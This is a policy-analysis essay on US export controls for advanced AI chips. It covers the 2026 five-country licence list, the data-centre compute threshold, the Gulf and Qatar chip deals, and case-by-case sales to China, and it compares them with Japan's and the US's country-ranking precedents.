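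The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release about remote access, doesn't explain the choice either, since it never mentions the five countries. Surprisingly, it states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS handles the licence applications and employs the agents who investigate smuggling, so it should have the best data on where chips are diverted. The public can't know how much of that data the drafters used.

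News coverage suggests two possible reasons for the rule's timing. Ang (2026) notes in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that it followed within days of reports about Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for suspected diversion. Wang (2026) places it ahead of a meeting between President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*. The Megaspeed reports could also explain why some of the Southeast Asian countries were named, but neither event explains why Brazil was.

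BIS's summary also describes no procedure for getting off the list. Anyone, including the five governments, may comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. But a government can't show that its risk is normal without knowing what counts as normal, and Brazil, like Poland in early 2025, lacks that information.

### The evidence for each country

The following table compares the five with two countries that BIS left out. Most of the entries are allegations that no court has tested.

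| Country | On the list | Public evidence of diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Headquarters of Megaspeed; charges against an executive over 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips |
| Malaysia | Yes | Alleged transit of 400 A100s; inquiry into a Megaspeed subsidiary |
| Thailand | Yes | Alleged route in two US prosecutions |
| Indonesia | Yes | Empty server racks at a Megaspeed subsidiary |
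| Brazil | Yes | No known case |
| Taiwan | No | Alleged first stop in a smuggling case worth at least $2.5 billion |
| India | No | US sanctions on several companies over goods sent to Russia |

The evidence on Thailand is about planned or blocked shipments, but it still suggests that smugglers thought the country a promising route.

Ang reports that Indonesian officials raided the office of PT Megaspeed International Indonesia earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request and found server racks without the processors that should have been in them. This suggests that nobody ever installed the chips there, but it doesn't show where they went. They could be in China or in a nearby warehouse.

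Much of the case against Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia thus concerns a single group of companies, but the alleged sums are large. Ang reports allegations, which Megaspeed denies, that the company funnelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries in the region. At CSIS's price of $25,000 per H100, $7.5 billion would buy up to 300,000 chips, six times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a second-tier country over three years. Even if only a third of the alleged amount reached Chinese firms, US officials had good reason to worry about the region. It is less clear that they had good reason to list whole countries, since BIS put Megaspeed itself on the Entity List a week after filing the rule.

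A conduct criterion would also have to count what the governments were doing about the problem. Indonesia carried out its raid months before the rule. Malaysia's trade ministry announced in July 2025 that exporters would need a permit to send US-made AI chips out of the country. On 13 November 2026, three days before BIS filed the rule, the ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into Malaysia. Singaporean officers had inspected Megaspeed together with BIS agents in 2025. Perhaps BIS considered all this and found it inadequate. Malaysia's permit requirement, for example, depends on how well customs officers check for permits. But when BIS gave its reason for listing the countries, it cited only their risk and did not mention what they had done to reduce it.

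Singapore's place on the list is also awkward because in December 2025 it was among the first countries to sign the declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership for securing the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. None of the other four was among those first signatories. Listing a partner isn't strictly a contradiction, since a country can be valuable in making chips and still have traders who smuggle them. But partnership, which seems to have counted for a lot in January 2025, didn't protect Singapore in November 2026.

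### Brazil

Brazil is the only Latin American country on the list (Lucas, 2026, *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA*). None of the five US prosecutions from 2025 and 2026 involves a Brazilian route, and the companies that BIS added to the Entity List along with Megaspeed are all in Southeast Asia.

The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says that the rule gives no reason for including Brazil. It suggests that the most likely explanation is a TikTok data centre under construction at Pecém, a port in the country's north-east. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese, so the project might well concern US officials.

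But Pecém would be a strange reason for listing Brazil as a *diversion* risk. Under the headquarters test, sellers have needed a licence since November 2023 to sell the chips to ByteDance or its subsidiaries. If a Brazilian company buys the chips and rents them to ByteDance, the new control on data centres applies once the quantity is large enough. That control exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that social media companies use, because BIS holds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. TikTok's video recommendations presumably qualify. So BIS had already covered the worrying uses of such a data centre and decided to allow the main harmless one, and a licence requirement for all of Brazil would mostly affect companies other than ByteDance.

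Those others include the Brazilian government. Queiroz thinks the rule could affect the government's plan to buy a supercomputer and the private data centres it encourages through its Redata scheme.

BIS may have had better reasons. It may have intelligence about smuggling through Brazil that it can't publish. It may also have anticipated that once exports to Southeast Asia need licences, smugglers could turn to Brazil, a large country that is trying to attract data centres and where big orders would seem normal. The second reason is a fairly sensible capability criterion, but it would apply just as well to other big countries that are building data centres, such as India.

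### Countries that BIS left out

Some countries with a poor record may be missing from the list only because they already needed a licence. The rule restored the older licence requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, so it did not have to name any country that this requirement covers.

That doesn't explain why Taiwan is not on the list. The alleged route in the most valuable of the five prosecutions began there, and by the alleged value of the goods, there is more public evidence against Taiwan than against Thailand. There is a good argument for leaving Taiwan off: its companies manufacture most of the chips and assemble many of the servers, so a licence requirement could hold up supply to everyone, including the United States. But that doesn't show that Taiwan's risk is lower. If BIS weighs the disruption a restriction would cause as well as the risk, its stated test of "higher-than-normal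 risk" is incomplete.

India is a closer comparison with Brazil. The October 2024 sanctions are at least some evidence of diversion, and BIS has published nothing comparable about Brazil.

The Commerce Secretary may add any country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The summary includes no requirement that the official consulted agree. Wang says this gives Howard Lutnick, the current Secretary, wide discretion.

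There is a practical case for this power, because smugglers can change routes in weeks and the old country groups became outdated when nobody updated them. But it creates uncertainty for every country that isn't on the list. A company planning a data centre in Chile, for example, has to consider that a licence requirement could take effect during construction, and it can't estimate the likelihood without knowing what triggers one.

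BIS also warned that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the export rules, or measures against individual companies and people. This is closer to a conduct criterion than anything BIS said about the five, because a government can choose to stop tolerating evasion. The summary doesn't define "tolerate", though, and a government that lacks inspectors may prosecute as few cases as one that deliberately ignores evasion.

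### The exemption for American companies

Chips for the five countries need no licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, and the first was due on 1 December 2026, according to Gayed (2026) in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

Four cloud companies might each want 2,000 H100s for neighbouring buildings in Johor, Malaysia. The American company can buy them without a licence. The Malaysian and Japanese companies must wait for a licence, and the Chinese company should expect to be refused one. The Japanese company could order the same chips for Tokyo without a licence, so BIS evidently doesn't object to the company itself. The American company's exemption shows that BIS doesn't treat the location alone as reason enough to require a licence either. Under the AI Diffusion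 Rule, the Japanese company would have had a presumption of approval in Malaysia.

The best defence of the exemption is that US authorities have more power over American companies. They can demand a parent company's records and prosecute its executives at home, and a large cloud company has far more to lose than a trader with a rented office. Still, all five prosecutions began with purchases or shipments in the United States, and the company that pleaded guilty in Texas was from Houston. An American headquarters makes a company easier to punish but doesn't ensure that it complies. As BIS summarises it, the exemption depends on headquarters and reporting, not on how well the company guards its chips. Monthly reports will also tend to reach officials after the chips have shipped.

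The exemption also has commercial effects. Gayed, who writes for investors, welcomes the rule as favouring American companies over foreign competitors in five fast-growing cloud markets. That seems right, since a customer in Johor who needs computing power this quarter will probably rent it from the company that doesn't have to wait. But this effect is weak evidence of the motive, because officials who cared only about security might also prefer the chips to be in American hands.

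### The worldwide control on data centres

The rule's other main control applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States and depends on whom they serve. A seller needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking.

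An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, which gives

12,000,000 / 15,832 = about 758

so a data centre can provide 757 H100s to Chinese companies and needs a licence at 758. At CSIS's price, that many chips would cost about $19 million. Together with their servers and cooling they would draw roughly a megawatt, which is very little by the standards of the industry. With Nvidia's newer B200, the limit is about 330 chips.

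BIS says it wants to stop such companies from training and running advanced models, but the chip threshold is low if training is the only concern. At peak speed, 758 H100s perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, so they would need 1.3 × 10^8 seconds, or just over four years, to reach the AI Diffusion Rule's frontier threshold of 10^26 operations. At 40% of peak speed, which is more realistic, they would need more than ten years. The chip threshold makes more sense as a guard against companies that combine computing power from several places, or that rent chips to run models rather than train them.

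BIS also tried to make the threshold hard to get around. According to Morrison Foerster:

- Data centres count as one if they are networked to share resources and balance their workloads as a unified whole.
- The control covers later changes of use. An operator that starts with local customers and takes on a large Chinese one afterwards needs a licence at that point.
- Sellers can't rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of US parts.

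A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. The sites might count as linked if the company connected them to train one large model, but probably not if it used them separately to answer its customers' queries. The control is therefore likely to restrict training models more than running them.

Readers could also easily disagree about how to count customers. Morrison Foerster describes computing power provided to "companies" above the threshold, whereas the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes computing power provided to "an entity". The difference may only be loose wording, but an operator with ten Chinese customers using 100 H100s each would need a licence on the first reading and not on the second. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and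 how computing power is added up towards it.

Data centres already over the limit must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, or they "face future export restrictions".

### Does the data-centre control make the list redundant?

It does for some purposes. These examples show which of the two requirements would apply:

| Buyer and use of the chips | Five-country list | Data-centre control |
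|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company, 1,000 H100s for Malaysian banks | Licence | No licence |
| Malaysian company, 1,000 H100s for a Chinese AI developer to rent | Licence | Licence |
| Malaysian company, 500 H100s for a Chinese AI developer to rent | Licence | No licence |
| American company in Malaysia, 1,000 H100s for a Chinese AI developer to rent | No licence | Licence |
| German company in Frankfurt, 1,000 H100s for a Chinese AI developer to rent | No licence | Licence |
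| Malaysian company with a secret plan to resell 1,000 H100s in China | Licence | No licence |

The two overlap only in the second row. The data-centre control works better for large-scale remote access because it also covers Frankfurt and American companies, and a Chinese customer gains nothing by moving to a country that isn't on the list.

Smuggling is different because the buyer deceives the seller. The company in the last row will say that the chips are for local hospitals, and a seller who believes this has no knowledge of anything wrong. Reselling the chips to China is already illegal, but the ban only helps if someone discovers the resale. Under the list, the seller must first apply to BIS, which can compare the application with its intelligence, ask for an inspection or attach conditions. How much this achieves depends on whether officials are better than sellers at spotting a false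 story. They probably are, although they will also have to review the applications for all the genuine hospitals.

So listing a country adds something to the rest of the rule when the main worry there is physical smuggling. The evidence that smuggling is the main worry is reasonable for Malaysia and Singapore and thinner for Thailand and Indonesia. If BIS listed Brazil because of what Chinese companies might do inside a Brazilian data centre, the listing adds little to the rest of the rule.

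### Reactions up to December 2026

None of the five governments reacted with open defiance in the first days. A Singapore government spokesperson called the country a "trusted international business hub" that did not condone companies using their association with it to get around other countries' laws, and said the government was going through the details with US authorities. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the country was prepared for the rule and did not want to be "a hub for transshipment" to China, and promised closer scrutiny of companies, especially data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the effects on investment. The Brazilian government was also assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília.

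The public label and the threat of a worse one led Thailand to promise tighter checks within a day, as BIS would have hoped. Whether Thailand keeps that promise may depend on whether it gets something for doing so.

Companies were mostly still working out what the rule meant. "It's still an interim rule," Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data-centre company Digital Realty, said on 17 November, according to Ang. Because Digital Realty is American, its own purchases would be exempt from the five-country requirement, but non-American tenants who bring their own chips would not be. Morrison Foerster advised operators and chip companies to consider raising concerns with BIS, directly or through trade associations.

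John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule on the day BIS filed it. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called the rule "an important step" and said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". However, BIS had been considering some sales of the slightly older H200 to China since January. The statement discusses only China, not Brazil or the other four countries whose buyers now need permission.

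## Does negotiating with each country avoid the anomalies?

Negotiation avoids some of the anomalies, because a government that bargains with one country at a time can write conditions for that country's data centres instead of giving Latvia and the United Arab Emirates the same quota. But while the United States relied on negotiation, between May 2025 and November 2026, access to chips also came to depend on investment pledges and diplomacy, which are poor evidence of where chips will end up.

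### What replaced the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and offended dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS promised to issue a replacement later. Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, spoke of sharing American AI with "trusted foreign countries" but did not say how a country would become trusted.

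The worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, but in the meantime BIS enforced only the parts that dated from October 2023. This settled the complaints of Poland, Portugal and Switzerland without bargaining, because their companies could buy chips again.

The Gulf states still needed permission because they were in D:4, the missile-technology group. Whether a country had to negotiate therefore depended on an old list. Saudi Arabia needed a deal, but Malaysia, already known as a smuggling route, did not.

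### The agreements with the Gulf states

In May 2025 the US and the UAE were discussing a draft agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until 2027, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). The Malay Mail (2025) reported that the arrangement might run until 2030 and faced opposition over national security. The Emirati company G42 would receive a fifth of the chips, and US companies building data centres in the UAE would receive the rest. Fortune put G42's share at 1 million to 1.5 million H100-equivalents over the life of the deal. G42 could have received about 320,000 by 2027 as an approved operator under the AI Diffusion Rule.

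The US approved the first licences later in 2025, after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States, according to The New Arab's *US approves Nvidia AI chip exports to UAE*. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that the licences covered American operators in the UAE but not G42. The UAE has committed to investing $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, or $140 billion a year. That is roughly a quarter of the UAE's annual output, so there is reason to doubt that all of it will arrive.

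G42 got its own approval on 19 November 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed it and the Saudi state-backed company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. By CSIS's conversion, 35,000 GB300s equal about 132,000 H100s, which is more than two and a half times the AI Diffusion Rule's allocation for a whole second-tier country but only about half of what the rule would have let an approved operator have by the end of 2026.

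On the day of the approval, Humain announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*), so the approval covered about 6% of the chips it wanted. The approval came hours after President Trump hosted the Saudi crown prince at an investment forum.

Qatar's agreement followed on 23 November 2026, four days after the rule that singled out five other countries took effect. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), Qatar may receive up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Its national AI company, QAI, may have 100,000, and the rest are for American-run data centres in the country. The department linked the deal to an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, which includes direct investment in the United States. The two countries also signed a critical minerals agreement,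 according to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* (2026).

Qatar has about 3 million people, so its allowance is one chip for every ten people, close to Malta's ratio under the AI Diffusion Rule. The department did not say which chips it meant, but most will probably be much faster than an H100. The allowance is six times a second-tier country's allocation if the chips are H100s, and about 23 times if they are GB300s.

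### Security conditions and deliveries

More is publicly known about the chip quantities than about the security terms. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that the department described the conditions for the two companies as "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but was still "engaging" with them about those conditions when it announced the approvals. For Qatar, the department listed the topics the terms cover: physical access, remote access and checks on customers. BIS is to monitor compliance in all three countries.

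The most detailed description comes from the UAE Embassy, an interested party. *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says that G42 is piloting a system that uses cryptography to track every workload and show US partners, in real time, who is using the company's American chips. If it works, it will deal with remote access far better than a country label can, because officials could see a Chinese customer using the chips wherever their owner was headquartered. But it is still a pilot, and a US official quoted by the embassy calls it a "voluntary framework".

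Deliveries have been much slower than the announcements. The UAE's ambassador said in May 2026, a year after the draft deal, that a first batch of Nvidia chips had arrived. He didn't say how many, and neither did Hancock in his November 2026 account of the Gulf projects. The first 500 megawatts of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi were due to come online in 2026.

The Saudi company Humain announced in October 2026 that it would install about 27,000 Nvidia processors in phases from the last quarter of the year, with larger deployments from mid-2027. This is fewer than the 35,000 the US government had approved eleven months earlier. Of the 84 megawatts Humain planned with Nvidia, 50 were for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

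### How the UAE moved up

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from D:3 and D:4 to A:5, the group that contains most of the United States' closest partners. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) presents the change as consistent with the two governments' AI agreement of May 2025. The UAE belongs to none of the four multilateral export control regimes, while Mexico belongs to three but remains in the less favoured A:6.

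BIS gave fuller reasons for promoting the UAE than it had given for any of the 18 first-tier destinations. Some concern the UAE's conduct. BIS called it a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods, and BIS keeps an export control officer there. BIS also cited the UAE's relationship with the United States, including its status as a "Major Defense Partner", its help during Operation Epic Fury (a US military operation against Iran) and its investments in the United States, which BIS valued at more than $1 trillion.

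Investment and military help have little to do with whether a trader in Dubai resells chips to China. They matter if the control is also meant to strengthen the US technology industry or reward allies, but then a poorer country with equally good customs checks will be treated worse. BIS did not say how much weight it gave each reason, so another government can't work out whether better enforcement alone would have been enough.

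*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found it unclear what the United States had received in return. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) points to the UAE's growing role in US strategy towards Iran and to revenue for American technology firms.

The promotion did not open the UAE to every buyer. BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips there and exempted only these groups:

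- **UAE government agencies**, though not state-owned companies or contractors.
- **G42 and Core42**, whose exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. BIS expects them to have become US companies by then or to apply again.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries:** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS says it will consider each applicant's record and ability to comply with the rules. This improves on the AI Diffusion Rule's first tier, which had no entry procedure, and lets BIS distinguish between careful and careless buyers in the same country.

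It also produced a new anomaly. A small American cloud company outside the eight needs a licence to put chips in Abu Dhabi under the terms BIS set in July, but needs none to put them in Malaysia under the terms it set in November, even though BIS considers Malaysia a higher-than-normal risk.

### Selling to China case by case

The most surprising change was for China itself. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the presumption of denial for H200-class chips with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must be within the bureau's ceiling on total processing performance (TPP), have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and already be on sale in the United States. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

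Most of the conditions protect American supply or give BIS information. The exporter has to certify that US customers will not wait longer for their orders and that factories won't divert capacity from chips for US buyers. It must also list any remote users that are in, or have a parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.

BIS then approved a great many chips. Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) describes records that a congressional committee released in November. In the six months from December 2025, US companies applied to sell over 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers, among them the carmaker BYD and the technology companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter, and some were for companies that the Pentagon believed had links to China's armed forces. (An approval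 is not a delivery, and the figures don't show how many chips the companies received.)

The total is nearly three times the 300,000 H100s that Megaspeed's alleged sales to Chinese firms could have paid for. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would equal almost 18 national allocations under the AI Diffusion Rule.

An order for 1,000 H200s shows what became of the ranking of countries. Between January and November 2026, BIS would have treated it like this:

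| Buyer | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Polish company in Warsaw | No licence |
| Malaysian company in Kuala Lumpur | No licence |
| Chinese company in Shanghai | Licence, case-by-case review if the conditions are met |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur | Licence, presumption of denial |
| University in Haiti | Licence, presumption of denial |

Haiti and China are both under US arms embargoes, but BIS relaxed its policy only for China and Macau. If the purpose is to keep computing power from rival armed forces, a Haitian university is surely less of a concern than a large Chinese technology company. BIS may have seen no need to act for Haiti because few people there would order the chips, but the policy would still be inconsistent.

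The policy for China is easier to defend if the chip matters as much as the country. China may get H200s but not the faster Blackwell chips, and exports of each product may not exceed half of its US sales. BIS says this will keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Officials can also see who has the chips when sales are licensed, which they can't do when chips are smuggled. On this view, the United States now tries to preserve a lead over China rather than refuse it all advanced chips.

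That aim makes it harder to justify restricting H200s in other countries. Someone who smuggles an H200 from Malaysia to Shanghai delivers a chip that BIS might have licensed for export there anyway. The restriction still has some purpose, because a smuggled chip could go to a military buyer that BIS would refuse. The original concern about diversion still applies to Blackwell chips, because BIS maintains a presumption of denial for exporting them to China.

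### The case for negotiating

Negotiated terms can match the particular risk in each country. The main worry about the Gulf states was the size of their planned data centres, and a quota designed for 150 countries was poorly suited to it. An agreement can specify who will operate each site and what officials may inspect. In both the UAE draft and the Qatari agreement, American companies would run most of the chips, which gives US authorities more power over how the chips are used.

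The United States can also use access to chips as leverage. In 2024 the Biden administration helped broker a partnership between Microsoft and G42. The law firm Steptoe notes that G42 had to adopt new security measures and reduce its ties to Chinese technology firms. A fixed tier gives a country less reason to make such changes, especially if it cannot move up.

A sympathetic analysis, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), treats the Gulf approvals as part of "Compute Diplomacy" and as a regulatory precedent. They may well be a precedent, since the 2025 approvals probably made Qatar's easier to draft, and the Commerce Department said Qatar's security terms were like those of earlier deals in the region. If BIS published those terms, any country could see what it would have to accept.

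### The case against it

Small and poor countries have much less to offer. Jordan is in D:4, like Qatar, and has been a formal US ally since 1996, but its annual output is around $55 billion, so it cannot promise an economic partnership worth $1.2 trillion however well it guards its ports. Jordanian companies can still apply for ordinary licences and probably want far fewer chips, so the practical harm may be small for now. But if Jordan's controls are as good as Qatar's, it would be an anomaly for Qatar to have an assured supply while Jordan's companies must apply order by order.

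The outcomes are also hard to predict, even for rich countries. Saudi Arabia and the UAE got identical approvals in November 2025. By the following July, the UAE's G42 could import chips without a licence, and BIS had published no limit on the number, while Saudi Arabia had no such exemption. Formal review standards were not a reliable guide either. In October 2023 BIS promised a presumption of approval for most D:4 countries. Yet Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reports that the United States prohibited major exports to the Gulf until the 2025 deals because it feared that the chips would reach China.

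Personal relationships add to the uncertainty. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 before the company reappointed him, and Hancock reports that Gulf governments worried the upheaval might make Washington more reluctant to approve exports. One analyst Hancock quotes thought the deals were safe because they were based on agreements between governments. Still, a Saudi company planning a data centre should not have to consider who runs Nvidia when estimating whether its chips will arrive.

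Steptoe also warned in 2025 that separate deals could leave controls that differ from country to country, making it easier to divert chips to China. A Chinese buyer could look for the country with the weakest terms, and outsiders can't tell which one that is while the terms are secret. Steptoe thought other governments, such as the EU, might respond by building AI industries that depend less on the United States.

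### Why two Carnegie analysts preferred tiers

Five days before BIS gave up on the AI Diffusion Rule, two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment compared the alternatives. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, judged each by how it balanced control of the technology, promotion of US products and leverage over other governments:

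- **A revised tier system** would keep strict controls on arms-embargoed countries, looser ones on a broad middle group and few or none on close allies. They preferred this option, with changes such as a larger favoured group.
- **An American monopoly** would restrict chips everywhere, allies included. It would shut US cloud companies out of foreign markets and deprive them of electricity in countries such as Canada and Norway. Japan and the Netherlands might also stop cooperating on controls for chip-making equipment.
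- **Repeal without replacement** would please industry, but smuggling through third countries would continue and the United States would lose its leverage.
- **Separate deals with each country** would give Washington bargaining power, but it would have to conduct dozens of negotiations and decide thousands of licence applications.

Their main argument against relying on deals was administrative. Four departments (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State) can each vote to refuse a licence or attach conditions, and a dispute can in theory reach the president. Without a general policy, officials might approve almost nothing. Under pressure to make a deal, they might also give away too much. The authors' example was trading advanced chips for larger purchases of American soybeans.

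The United States has since combined the last two options. It left most countries without a licence requirement and made deals with a few rich states that still faced one. This largely avoided the logjam the authors feared, because Washington never had to bargain with 150 governments at once. Even so, a year passed between the UAE's draft deal and the first reported delivery. The workload could grow now that BIS has added five countries with large data-centre plans or ambitions to the list of those that need permission.

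Their other objections have held up better. They predicted that new controls in Southeast Asia would push smugglers towards India, other parts of Asia or Latin America, and force Washington into further rounds of restrictions. BIS may have listed Brazil to pre-empt such a shift, but there is no known case of smugglers moving there. The doubts about what Washington gained from the UAE also fit their warning about lopsided deals.

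Countries would still bargain under a tier system. The two authors wanted governments to know that they could move up, but advised Washington not to specify exactly which reforms it would take, to keep its leverage. A government in Poland's position in early 2025 would then have a better chance of promotion, but would still have to guess which reforms would be enough. Leverage and predictability conflict here, because a country that knows the exact conditions can meet them and stop there, while one that doesn't may offer more than the security risk requires.

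## What do other country lists show about the choice of criteria?

Governments have sorted countries for other purposes for decades, and some have told a low-ranked country exactly what to do to move up. Five lists are useful to compare with chip tiers. Three concern export controls: Japan's list of preferred destinations, the US exception for strategic trade, and a 2024 US exception for countries with equivalent controls. The other two are the Financial Action Task Force's money-laundering "grey list" and the US Visa Waiver Program. All five lists mix status and conduct criteria, in different proportions, and each has produced a disputed placement.

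### Japan removes South Korea and takes it back

Japan exempts a group of countries from its "catch-all" controls, which can require a licence even for unlisted goods if they could end up in weapons. According to Takayama, in *An Update of Licensing Policies and Procedures on Export Controls*, a country qualified if it had joined the treaties on weapons of mass destruction and all the multilateral export control regimes, and had catch-all controls of its own. In July 2019 the group had 27 countries. South Korea had been in it since 2004 and was the only Asian member.

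The cabinet decides which countries are on the list, on a proposal from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). On 1 July 2019 the ministry proposed removing South Korea. METI's *大韓民国向け輸出管理の運用の見直しについて* (2019) (roughly, "Review of export control practice for South Korea") gives two reasons, a breakdown of trust between the countries and "inappropriate" incidents in export control involving South Korea. METI did not describe the incidents. It also ended bulk licences for three materials that South Korean companies needed for chips and displays, so exporters had to apply for individual licences from 4 July.

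Japan's cabinet approved South Korea's removal from its trading list on 2 August 2019, although South Korea still belonged to all four export control regimes. Japan cited national security, but South Korea regarded the removal as retaliation in a dispute over wartime reparations, according to DW's *Japan removes South Korea from trading list* (2019). South Korea was the first country to lose its place on the list, according to Inquirer's *Japan ramps up row with South Korea, removing favored export status*.

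Some evidence supported the security argument. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises exporters, pointed to 156 illegal exports of sensitive goods from South Korea, about half of them related to biological and chemical weapons. The number had tripled in three years. But South Korea had detected these exports itself, so the increase could reflect better enforcement, more smuggling, or both.

The removal affected exporters less than the reaction suggested. CISTEC's *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls* (2019) explains that only the simplest type of bulk licence became unusable. Companies with strict internal controls could keep using another type, which covered any country in the multilateral regimes. Takayama estimated that an individual licence would take 40 to 50 days if there were no concerns.

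The diplomatic damage was much greater. According to METI's chronology, South Korea had announced by 13 August that it would take Japan off its own list of favoured countries, and by 23 August that it would end an intelligence-sharing agreement, a decision it later suspended. In the autumn the two governments held consultations at the World Trade Organization.

In May 2020 South Korea said it had fixed the weaknesses in its export controls that Japan had complained about, but Japan did not restore the country to the list until relations improved three years later. After a summit in March 2023, Japan lifted its restrictions on the three materials and South Korea withdrew its trade complaint, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Reinstate Japan's White List from the 24th*.

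METI checked South Korea's controls in two rounds of talks. METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) describes the first, a three-day review that ended on 16 March, the day of the summit, and covered the country's export control authority and its rules for the three materials. Eight more days of talks followed in April. METI's *Call for Public Comments on the Bill for the Cabinet Order* (2023) reports the conclusion that South Korea's efforts were as effective as Japan's. The cabinet restored the country's place from 21 July 2023, as METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order to Partially Amend the Export Trade* (2023) sets out, almost four years after the removal took effect.

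The final review did apply a conduct criterion, and it needed only eleven days of meetings. South Korea may have improved its controls between 2020 and 2023, but METI published no comparison, and the timing suggests that diplomacy decided when the review took place. A clear entry test for chip tiers would likewise give a country little protection if the government could remove it for reasons outside the test. If a government has a real security concern but keeps its evidence secret, the other side will assume that the motive is political.

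### India's promotion without the fourth regime

The US exception called Strategic Trade Authorization lets exporters send many sensitive goods to favoured countries without an individual licence if the recipient gives written assurances. Countries in Group A:5 get the widest access and those in A:6 get less. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moves a country between the two groups by amending the table that lists them.

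The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved India up to Country Group A:5 on 3 August 2018. It noted that India had joined three export control regimes: the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. India had not joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which seven states had founded in response to India's first nuclear test.

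India's promotion was open to dispute because it was not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a strict official could say that it had failed the test most relevant to its history. However, the group admits members by consensus, and China opposed India's entry. If BIS had required membership of all four regimes, it would have let China decide how freely American companies could sell to India.

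India was not a member of the nuclear group, and BIS also kept it out of A:4, the column for that group, so exporters still needed a licence for the nuclear items that depend on that column. BIS's table puts Estonia in A:5 alongside India, although Estonia is not in the missile regime.

The decision was still partly about partnership and trade. BIS said the new position suited India's status as a "Major Defense Partner". Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said US companies could now export "a much wider range of products" to Indian technology and military customers, according to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Elevates India to Strategic Trade Authorization Tier 1 Status* (2018). BIS took no public comments beforehand, saying the rule involved foreign affairs.

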